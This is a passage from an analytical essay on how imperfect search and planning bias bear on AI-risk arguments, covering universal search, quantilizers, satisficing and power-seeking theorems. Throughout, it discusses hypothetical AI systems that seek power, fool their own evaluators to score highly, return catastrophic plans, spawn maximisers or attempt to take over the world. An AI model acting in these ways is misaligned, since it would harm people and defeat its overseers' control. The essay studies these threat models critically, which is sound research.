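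Igel and Toussaint conclude in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the theorem is unlikely to apply to the problems people care about. They report that, for a set of equally likely problems, all algorithms tie if and only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. The six patterns above fail this test because shuffling "bad, bad, good" can give "bad, good, bad", which is not one of the six. Delivery rounds also fail it, because shuffling the lengths of a courier's routes at random would usually give lengths that no road map could produce.

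Knowing only that the world has some structure doesn't help a planner much. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) assumed that problems are more likely if a shorter computer program can generate them. Some algorithms then do better than others, but they proved that, under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm needs far fewer tests than random search to find the best option. To do much better, a planner needs more specific knowledge, such as a road map.

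A general planner usually has such knowledge, because it receives a description of the problem. It can rule out many routes by calculation without testing them, so the theorem is a poor argument against planners that can read their model. The theorem is relevant to the objection because a planner may not know which search algorithm suits its next problem.

A planner that picks the search algorithm that did best on earlier problems is relying on future problems being like past ones. Wolpert shows this by comparing a scientist who chooses the method with the best record on held-out tests with another who chooses the one with the worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, they do equally well. Almost nobody would follow the second scientist, though, and Wolpert agrees that it is hard to construct cases in which the second one wins.

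### Running every program

A planner that can't tell which search is best can run several in parallel. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber gives the example of a designer who can't decide between two search methods. If the planner runs both, giving each half the time, it takes at most about twice as long as the better method would alone.

Leonid Levin's *universal search*, from 1973, extends this to every possible program. It applies to problems in which a computer can check a proposed answer:

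1. Give each program p a share P(p) of the computing time, with larger shares for shorter programs.
2. Set a total time T and run every program for up to P(p) × T, including the time needed to check its answer.
3. If no program solves the problem, double T and start again.

If some program p would solve the problem in time t, the search succeeds once T reaches t / P(p). Because T doubles each round, the last round takes less than 2t / P(p). All the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so the whole search takes less than 4t / P(p). The factor 4 / P(p) stays the same as problems get larger, so Levin's method is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor.

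The constant can be enormous. If each extra bit of length halves a program's share, a 20-bit program gets a share of about one in a million. If that program runs in one second, the search is guaranteed to finish within about seven weeks. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, the guarantee is about 1.6 × 10²³ years, although 100 bits is less than 13 characters of ordinary text.

Marcus Hutter's algorithm, from 2002, has a much smaller factor. It spends part of its time searching for proofs that a program solves the problem correctly within a certain time, and it mostly runs the program with the best proven limit. Its running time is less than five times that of the best such program, plus a fixed amount for finding the proof. Hutter could reduce the factor of five to almost one. But the fixed amount may again be huge, and Schmidhuber says both methods may be seen as "academic exercises".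 Planning remains hard with either method, since even the best program may take exponential time.

Schmidhuber proposes a more practical standard, *bias-optimality*. A bias-optimal search gives each candidate program its fair share of the total time and no more. If a program that solves the problem has a 10 per cent share and needs six minutes, the search is guaranteed to solve the problem within an hour. His own system, OOPS, can take up to a small multiple of that time, such as eight times as long, or eight hours in this example.

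OOPS also learns from earlier problems by keeping the programs that solved them. New programs can copy or change these, and can also rewrite the shares given to later instructions. Schmidhuber trained OOPS on 30 simple tasks that involved writing a row of 1s followed by an equal number of 2s. It then learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with up to 30 disks. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves. OOPS found code that reused its earlier work and made the search about 1,000 times faster.

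The "bias" in Schmidhuber's term "bias-optimality" refers to the shares P. Bias-optimality guarantees how well the search uses those shares, but it doesn't determine where they should come from. Suppose two programs each produce a different valid plan in one second, and the first has a share of 1/100 and the second 1/10,000. Levin's search will return the first program's plan. If the shares are swapped, it will return the second's. Writing the programs in a different language could swap the shares, because it changes which programs are short.

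### What a planner can correct in itself

A planner can remove a bias if it can check its results independently and the improvement is worth the computation. The nearest-first planner meets both conditions, because it can check its results on small rounds against exact answers from brute force, and a better search would benefit all its later rounds.

Without an independent check, a planner may never detect the bias, just as KataGo's games against itself didn't expose its weakness to the ring attack.

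A more basic problem for the objection is that it requires the improvement to be worth the computation. If a planner always drives a loop clockwise and loses nothing by its own utility function, removing that habit would take computation and gain nothing. Removing a habit that causes a small loss may not be worthwhile either. If a route that saves ten minutes takes two hours to find, a planner that reasons perfectly about its own computation will keep the worse route. The objection's first step therefore covers only biases that lose the planner more than removing them would, and the other biases can still affect which street the van is on at ten o'clock.

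A planner can only exchange its other biases for different ones. If it can't examine every plan, it favours those it examines early, whatever order it uses. Choosing the order at random makes it unpredictable which plans are favoured, but discards whatever the planner knew about where good plans tend to be. Running several algorithms in parallel reduces dependence on any one, but leaves less time for each.

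The shares in universal search are the clearest example. OOPS can replace its initial shares with ones that suit its problems better, which may make it far more capable. But it finds the programs that choose the new shares by searching with the old ones, on the problems it happens to meet first.

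## What follows for arguments that assume an optimising AI

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume a machine that finds the best possible way to reach its goal. Planners mostly don't do this on hard problems, which seems to weaken these arguments. How much it weakens each one depends on how close to optimal the planner's solutions must be for the argument to hold.

### The planning oracle

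In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his complaint that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes, shows the best one, and then leaves the user to decide whether to take it.

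Karnofsky thought that a much more general AI could work the same way. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. Nothing in a tool's instructions would lead it to trick the user, so he expected tools to be far safer. He had sketched such a program in a few lines of code. It predicts the outcome of each of "all possible actions", computes the utility, and reports the action with the highest utility.

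Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that no such program could go through all possible actions. Even for finding routes, he would start with A\* and switch to weighted A\* if that was too slow, which would give up the guarantee of the best route. For harder and more general problems, he expected at best a good answer that depended on both the utility function and which solutions the planner's algorithms could easily invent.

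He used Rubik's Cube to argue that strong plans need strong internal search. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and nobody can find such solutions by unaided thought. A planning oracle that did better than humanity would therefore have to do original computer science and write its own programs. This involves much more than scoring a list of routes, and much could go wrong inside the machine before it reported anything.

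Critics answered that ordinary planning software such as Google Maps is a counterexample, because it is useful and does no original research. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky had dismissed a vast range of possible tools because a few of them would be dangerous. Another pointed out that automated theorem provers had found results that people hadn't, without rewriting their own code.

The evidence on Rubik's Cube is mixed. Specialised programs find shortest solutions much faster than general planners, so a better algorithm matters a great deal. But DeepCubeA relied on a heuristic that a neural network had learned in advance. A strong planner needs a strong algorithm, which it can acquire before it is given a problem.

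Neither Karnofsky's argument nor Yudkowsky's depends on the planner finding the optimal solution. Karnofsky's requires only that programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, which is as easy with weighted A\* as with an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's requires the planner to make better plans than people can.

Planning can be separated from acting, but the separation is easy to undo. A language model can write out a plan and stop, or a harness can carry out the actions the model chooses. In 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, asked Karnofsky whether adding a loop that acted on a tool's answers would turn it into an agent, and Karnofsky replied that it probably would. Several commenters expected people to add the loop because waiting for human approval is slow. Stock traders who compete over milliseconds, for example, can't wait for it.

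Explaining the plan may be harder than separating it from the action. The full reason for a chess program's move is a tree of billions of positions, and people may be unable to check a prediction that a certain DNA sequence will produce a cure for cancer. The designer could require that the user understand the plan, but then the program's score would depend on the user's reactions. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the disease is incurable, the patient commits suicide, and by the program's measure it has removed the disease at no cost. A weak search could find that plan, since it consists of a single message, so the fault lies in the utility function.

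### A plan drawn at random

In 2023 Rob Bensinger made an argument that doesn't need an optimiser. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* asks what would happen if someone drew a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. All that the person knows about the plan is that it would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone:

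1. The goal is so hard that reaching it usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats, almost whatever the goal is.
3. People are made of usable material, depend on food, water and air that the plan could use for something else, and might build a rival AI.

The danger, on this view, is in the task itself, so it makes no difference whether the planner is an agent or a tool.

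Showing that real planners miss the optimum doesn't weaken Bensinger's argument from randomly drawn successful plans, because a random successful plan is also far from optimal. Apart from the weighting by length, Bensinger's draw selects a plan the way a planner with zero planning bias would.

The more serious objection is that real planners are biased, because their search algorithm and training determine which successful plans they are likely to return. A computational physicist who doubts that AI will soon destroy humanity similarly argues that developers build and select whole AI systems to do what people want, rather than picking them at random from all possible systems.

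Suppose 1,000 plans would reach the goal and 990 of them are catastrophic. The risk depends on how strongly the planner favours the other ten:

| How many times likelier each safe plan is than each catastrophic one | Chance of a catastrophic plan |
|---|---|
| 1 (random draw) | 99% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

Counting the safe and unsafe plans is therefore a poor way to predict which kind a planner will return. Even a preference of 10,000 to one is weaker than that of a deterministic planner, which returns the same one of 1,000 plans every time. The result depends on whether the planner's biases favour the safe plans, and nothing guarantees that they do.

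Bensinger can reply that the danger lies in what successful plans have in common, such as seizing resources. But he says that the vast majority of these plans are dangerous, not all of them, so a bias could still favour a safe one. He thinks developers would need a system that draws from a much narrower set of plans that are still powerful. He believes that current machine learning is on track to produce something more like a random plan than the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he admits that neither comparison is very accurate. Training a system to imitate people doesn't reassure him, because a program can model people without being like them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

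The argument seems strongest for open-ended goals. The courier's planner can't return a plan that steals other firms' vans, because its model contains no such action, just as AlphaTensor couldn't use fractions. It would be harder to keep dangerous actions out of a model that included every action that might help to emulate a brain. But nobody has counted the plans for such a goal or measured how training would weight them, so Bensinger's "very high probability" rests on judgement about both.

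### Choosing the maximum over all plans

Some of the most extreme predictions about AI come from assuming that it considers every possible plan. In a 2022 essay with Garrett Baker, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that choosing the highest-scoring of all possible plans is a bad design and a bad model of how real agents think.

Suppose an AI's goal is to make diamonds. It scores each plan by simulating people who study the plan for 5,000 years and then write down how many diamonds it would produce. Some plans would confuse the simulated people so badly that they wrote down an enormous number. A search over every possible plan is certain to find these plans and rank them above every plan that makes diamonds, which is the optimizer's curse at its strongest.

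Turner found the same problem with goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers. He took this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the design, not the complexity of the goal.

He compares two boys whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One comes to value hard work, and the other her rating of his work. They behave alike while she is cleverer than they are. Later, the boy who values the rating discovers that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve him, so the boy spends less time studying and more time near the gym. The boy who values hard work has no reason to look for such tricks.

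The optimizer's curse also affects ordinary decisions, but only mildly. Turner might pass over the best of three research projects because he was in a bad mood when he considered it, and he would lose some time. He has few options, and nobody has searched for ones that would fool him.

His argument requires only a search wide enough to reach the flaws in the evaluation, not one that finds a literal maximum. Best-of-N sampling goes wrong in this way when N is too large.

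One critic replied that people will probably build planning against a utility function into powerful AI systems anyway. A developer may generate several plans and pick the best, or use Monte Carlo tree search, or a network may learn to plan during training. The critic thought such systems might tend to disempower humanity and knew of no equally capable method that was safe. Advising against building systems that search for high-scoring plans would then help little, unless planning turned out to be ineffective or everyone could agree to avoid it. The critic also doubted that fooling an evaluation inside the AI's own reasoning had much to do with taking dangerous actions.

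Turner answered that he objected to designs that make the AI seek a high score from an evaluator instead of the thing the evaluator is supposed to measure, not to planning itself. He added that an AI with bad values would be deadly however it planned.

Turner seems right about the idealisation. How a planner behaves when it examines a thousand plans is little evidence of how one that examined every plan would behave, and vice versa. His argument is less reassuring about real systems because developers can widen the search, and they have a reason to do so as long as the results improve.

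### Theorems about seeking power

Turner's earlier thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarises the best-known mathematical argument about optimal AI, a theorem that he and his colleagues published in 2021. The theorem is that when an agent can observe its whole environment, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power, in the sense of staying alive and keeping options open.

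The video game Pac-Man shows how the proof works. In the example that Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use, Pac-Man can go left and die at once to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
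|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

For every assignment of utilities in which death is best, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives an assignment in which survival is best. The swaps never produce the same assignment twice, so survival is best at least twice as often as death.

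This version assumes an optimal agent, but Turner and Tadepalli found that the counting works for many other decision rules. They consider any rule that takes a setting, called θ, and picks outcomes with certain probabilities. The setting could be a utility function, the reward in a training process or just a number. A rule is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if there are n ways of rearranging its setting that meet these conditions:

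- each one turns a setting that favours A into one that favours B;
- all the new settings are allowed;
- different rearrangements never lead to the same new setting.

Among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many then favour B over A as favour A over B. For Pac-Man, A is death and B is the two kinds of fruit. Some very crude rules pass the test:

| Rule | Settings that make death likelier than survival |
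|---|---|
| Pick the outcome with the highest utility | 2 of 6 |
| Pick an outcome at random | None, since survival always has a 2/3 chance |
| Read a number from 1 to 6 and die only if it is 1 | 1 of 6 |
| Always die | All |

The last rule isn't retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

The theorem therefore requires that the decision rule respond to its setting in the right way, but not that it be optimal. A useful AI seems to need something like this property, because a developer can direct it to many tasks by changing its reward only if its behaviour depends on the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, and that this could eventually produce agents that take power from people.

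The theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion. "Most" refers to a count of rearranged reward settings, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling numbers. The no-free-lunch theorem has a similar weakness, since it treats every problem as equally likely. The count also depends on what the model treats as a separate outcome. If the game distinguished death by a red ghost from death by a blue one, there would be two ways to die and two to survive, and death would be best in half the settings. "Power" in the game means only that Pac-Man can still act afterwards.

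Turner himself has reservations about applying results on optimal policies to real AI. In 2022 he and Tadepalli extended the theorem because, they wrote, the world isn't fully observable and trained agents may not be even approximately optimal. They added in a footnote that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. Reward changes the network during training, but the agent may not keep pursuing reward in unfamiliar situations. Rearranging the rewards might then not rearrange the agent's goals as the proof requires. Someone would have to show that a given training process is retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that such processes are too complicated to write down and evaluate explicitly.

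### Quantilizers

If wide searches are dangerous when the utility function is flawed, a designer might limit the search on purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announces a design by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, for doing this. Her example of the problem is an AI told to make money on the stock market, whose utility function ignores whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of acting, such as copying human traders. It then does the following:

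1. It ranks the actions by the utility function.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the base distribution. If q is 0.1, it keeps the top 10 per cent.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With q = 1, this is pure imitation. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base distribution allows.

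No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. So if the unmeasured harm from a typical base action averages C, the quantilizer's average harm is at most C/q. The proof takes one step. Average harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, and every probability in the sum has grown by a factor of at most 1/q. (The bound applies to harms only. Unmeasured benefits can't be set against them.)

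Suppose human traders' plans earn between $0 and $1 million, spread evenly, except that one plan in 10,000 earns slightly more and causes a crash that costs other people $50 million. The utility function doesn't count that loss.

| q | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Average cost of crashes | Profit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | $500,000 | 0.01% | $5,000 | $495,000 |
| 0.1 | $950,000 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $900,000 |
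| 0.01 | $995,000 | 1% | $500,000 | $495,000 |
| Maximiser | $1 million | 100% | $50 million | −$49 million |

Compared with imitation, setting q = 0.1 nearly doubles the profit at a small risk. The maximiser earns only about 5 per cent more than q = 0.1 does and always causes a crash.

According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no method gets more utility than quantilization when a designer limits how much likelier any action may become. Best-of-N is similarly limited in how much it can favour an answer.

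The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If a designer used Bensinger's random successful plans, 99 per cent of which are catastrophic in the example above, the harm would be enormous even with q = 1. Turner raises the same doubt about choosing uniformly from all possible plans. A distribution that imitates people is a better base, but it makes rare achievements hard. If a human team would find a particular cure once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it reliably, and the bound then allows up to a billion times the usual harm.

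Plans with many steps are another problem. An AI that applies q = 0.1 separately to each of ten actions can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, even though every action in it looks fairly normal. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but it requires a base distribution over them, which may be much harder to get.

### Stopping at the first adequate plan

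A satisficing planner limits optimisation more simply, because a plan that fools the evaluation does no damage if the search stops before reaching it.

Everything then depends on the order of the search. Suppose Pac-Man accepts the first outcome with a utility of at least 5. With the same six assignments as before, he can check the ghost first or last:

| Utilities of ghost, cherry, apple | Order: ghost, cherry, apple | Order: cherry, apple, ghost |
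|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 10, 0, 5 | Ghost | Apple |
| 5, 10, 0 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 5, 0, 10 | Ghost | Apple |
| 0, 10, 5 | Cherry | Cherry |
| 0, 5, 10 | Cherry | Cherry |

The goals are the same in both columns, but Pac-Man dies in four of the six cases with one order and in none with the other. In the ghost-first order, the rule isn't retargetable from death to survival, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't apply to it.

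A designer might therefore want the planner to examine plans in order from mildest to most extreme. One participant in an online discussion of this idea noted that extra computing power would then be harmless, because the planner would stop at the same plan. Extra options could still be dangerous if the ordering put an extreme one among the mild ones.

Another participant imagined a man asking an AI to get him a cheeseburger with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The local burger place is closed, so the AI turns to the next simplest plan, handing the problem to more computers. It instructs them to make the probability as high as possible, because that is slightly simpler to write than a target of 90 per cent. An AI that stops at the first adequate plan can therefore still create a maximiser.

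The plans in this story were ordered by simplicity, which is easy to program but doesn't match what people mean by "extreme". Ordering plans by cost, or limiting the cost to $10, requires deciding what counts as a cost. For example, it isn't clear how much it costs for the AI to post a message asking the burger company for a free voucher. Choosing at random among all the adequate plans needs no ordering, but for an ambitious goal this is the same as Bensinger's random draw.

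### Less predictable, less capable and safer

People sometimes argue that if a planner doesn't find the optimum, it is less of a threat, without saying which of several things they mean by "less of a threat".

An imperfect planner is often less predictable in detail than an optimal one, because an observer who knows only its goal can't tell which of many good plans its search will reach. But an observer who can't work out the optimal plan couldn't have predicted an optimal planner's moves either. Someone with the planner's code can often run it to see what it does. The result may also be predictable even when the moves aren't, as with a strong chess program.

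Imperfect search makes a planner less capable than an ideal one, but people aren't ideal planners either. For an argument about competition between humans and AI, the relevant standard is efficiency relative to humans. KataGo shows that a program can be far better than people in nearly all positions and predictably worse in a few. The physicist who objected to treating AIs as random draws expects such flaws to be common, particularly in tasks the AI wasn't trained for. He therefore expects an attempt to take over the world to fail somewhere. One critic replied that developers will want AIs that can plan strategy, persuade people, break into computers and run large organisations. Those skills overlap with the ones needed to take power much more than chess does.

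The flaws also help only if somebody finds them in time. KataGo's attackers could practise against a fixed copy. A developer can test an AI in a similar way before release, but people who first face it in a real conflict can't try again after losing.

Whether imperfect search makes an AI safer depends on its utility function. Suppose a delivery firm's AI has a utility function that leaves out danger to pedestrians, and the fastest route crosses a school playground at lunchtime. A weak search may miss that route, which makes the children safer. Beam search's mistakes helped translation programs in the same way. But if the utility function gives the children's safety its proper weight, the best route avoids the playground, and a weak search may miss it and return one that crosses the playground. A designer who expects a limited search to make the AI safer is therefore relying on it to miss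 harmful plans more often than harmless ones. A quantilizer's base distribution gives some reason to expect that, but a shortage of computing time alone does not.
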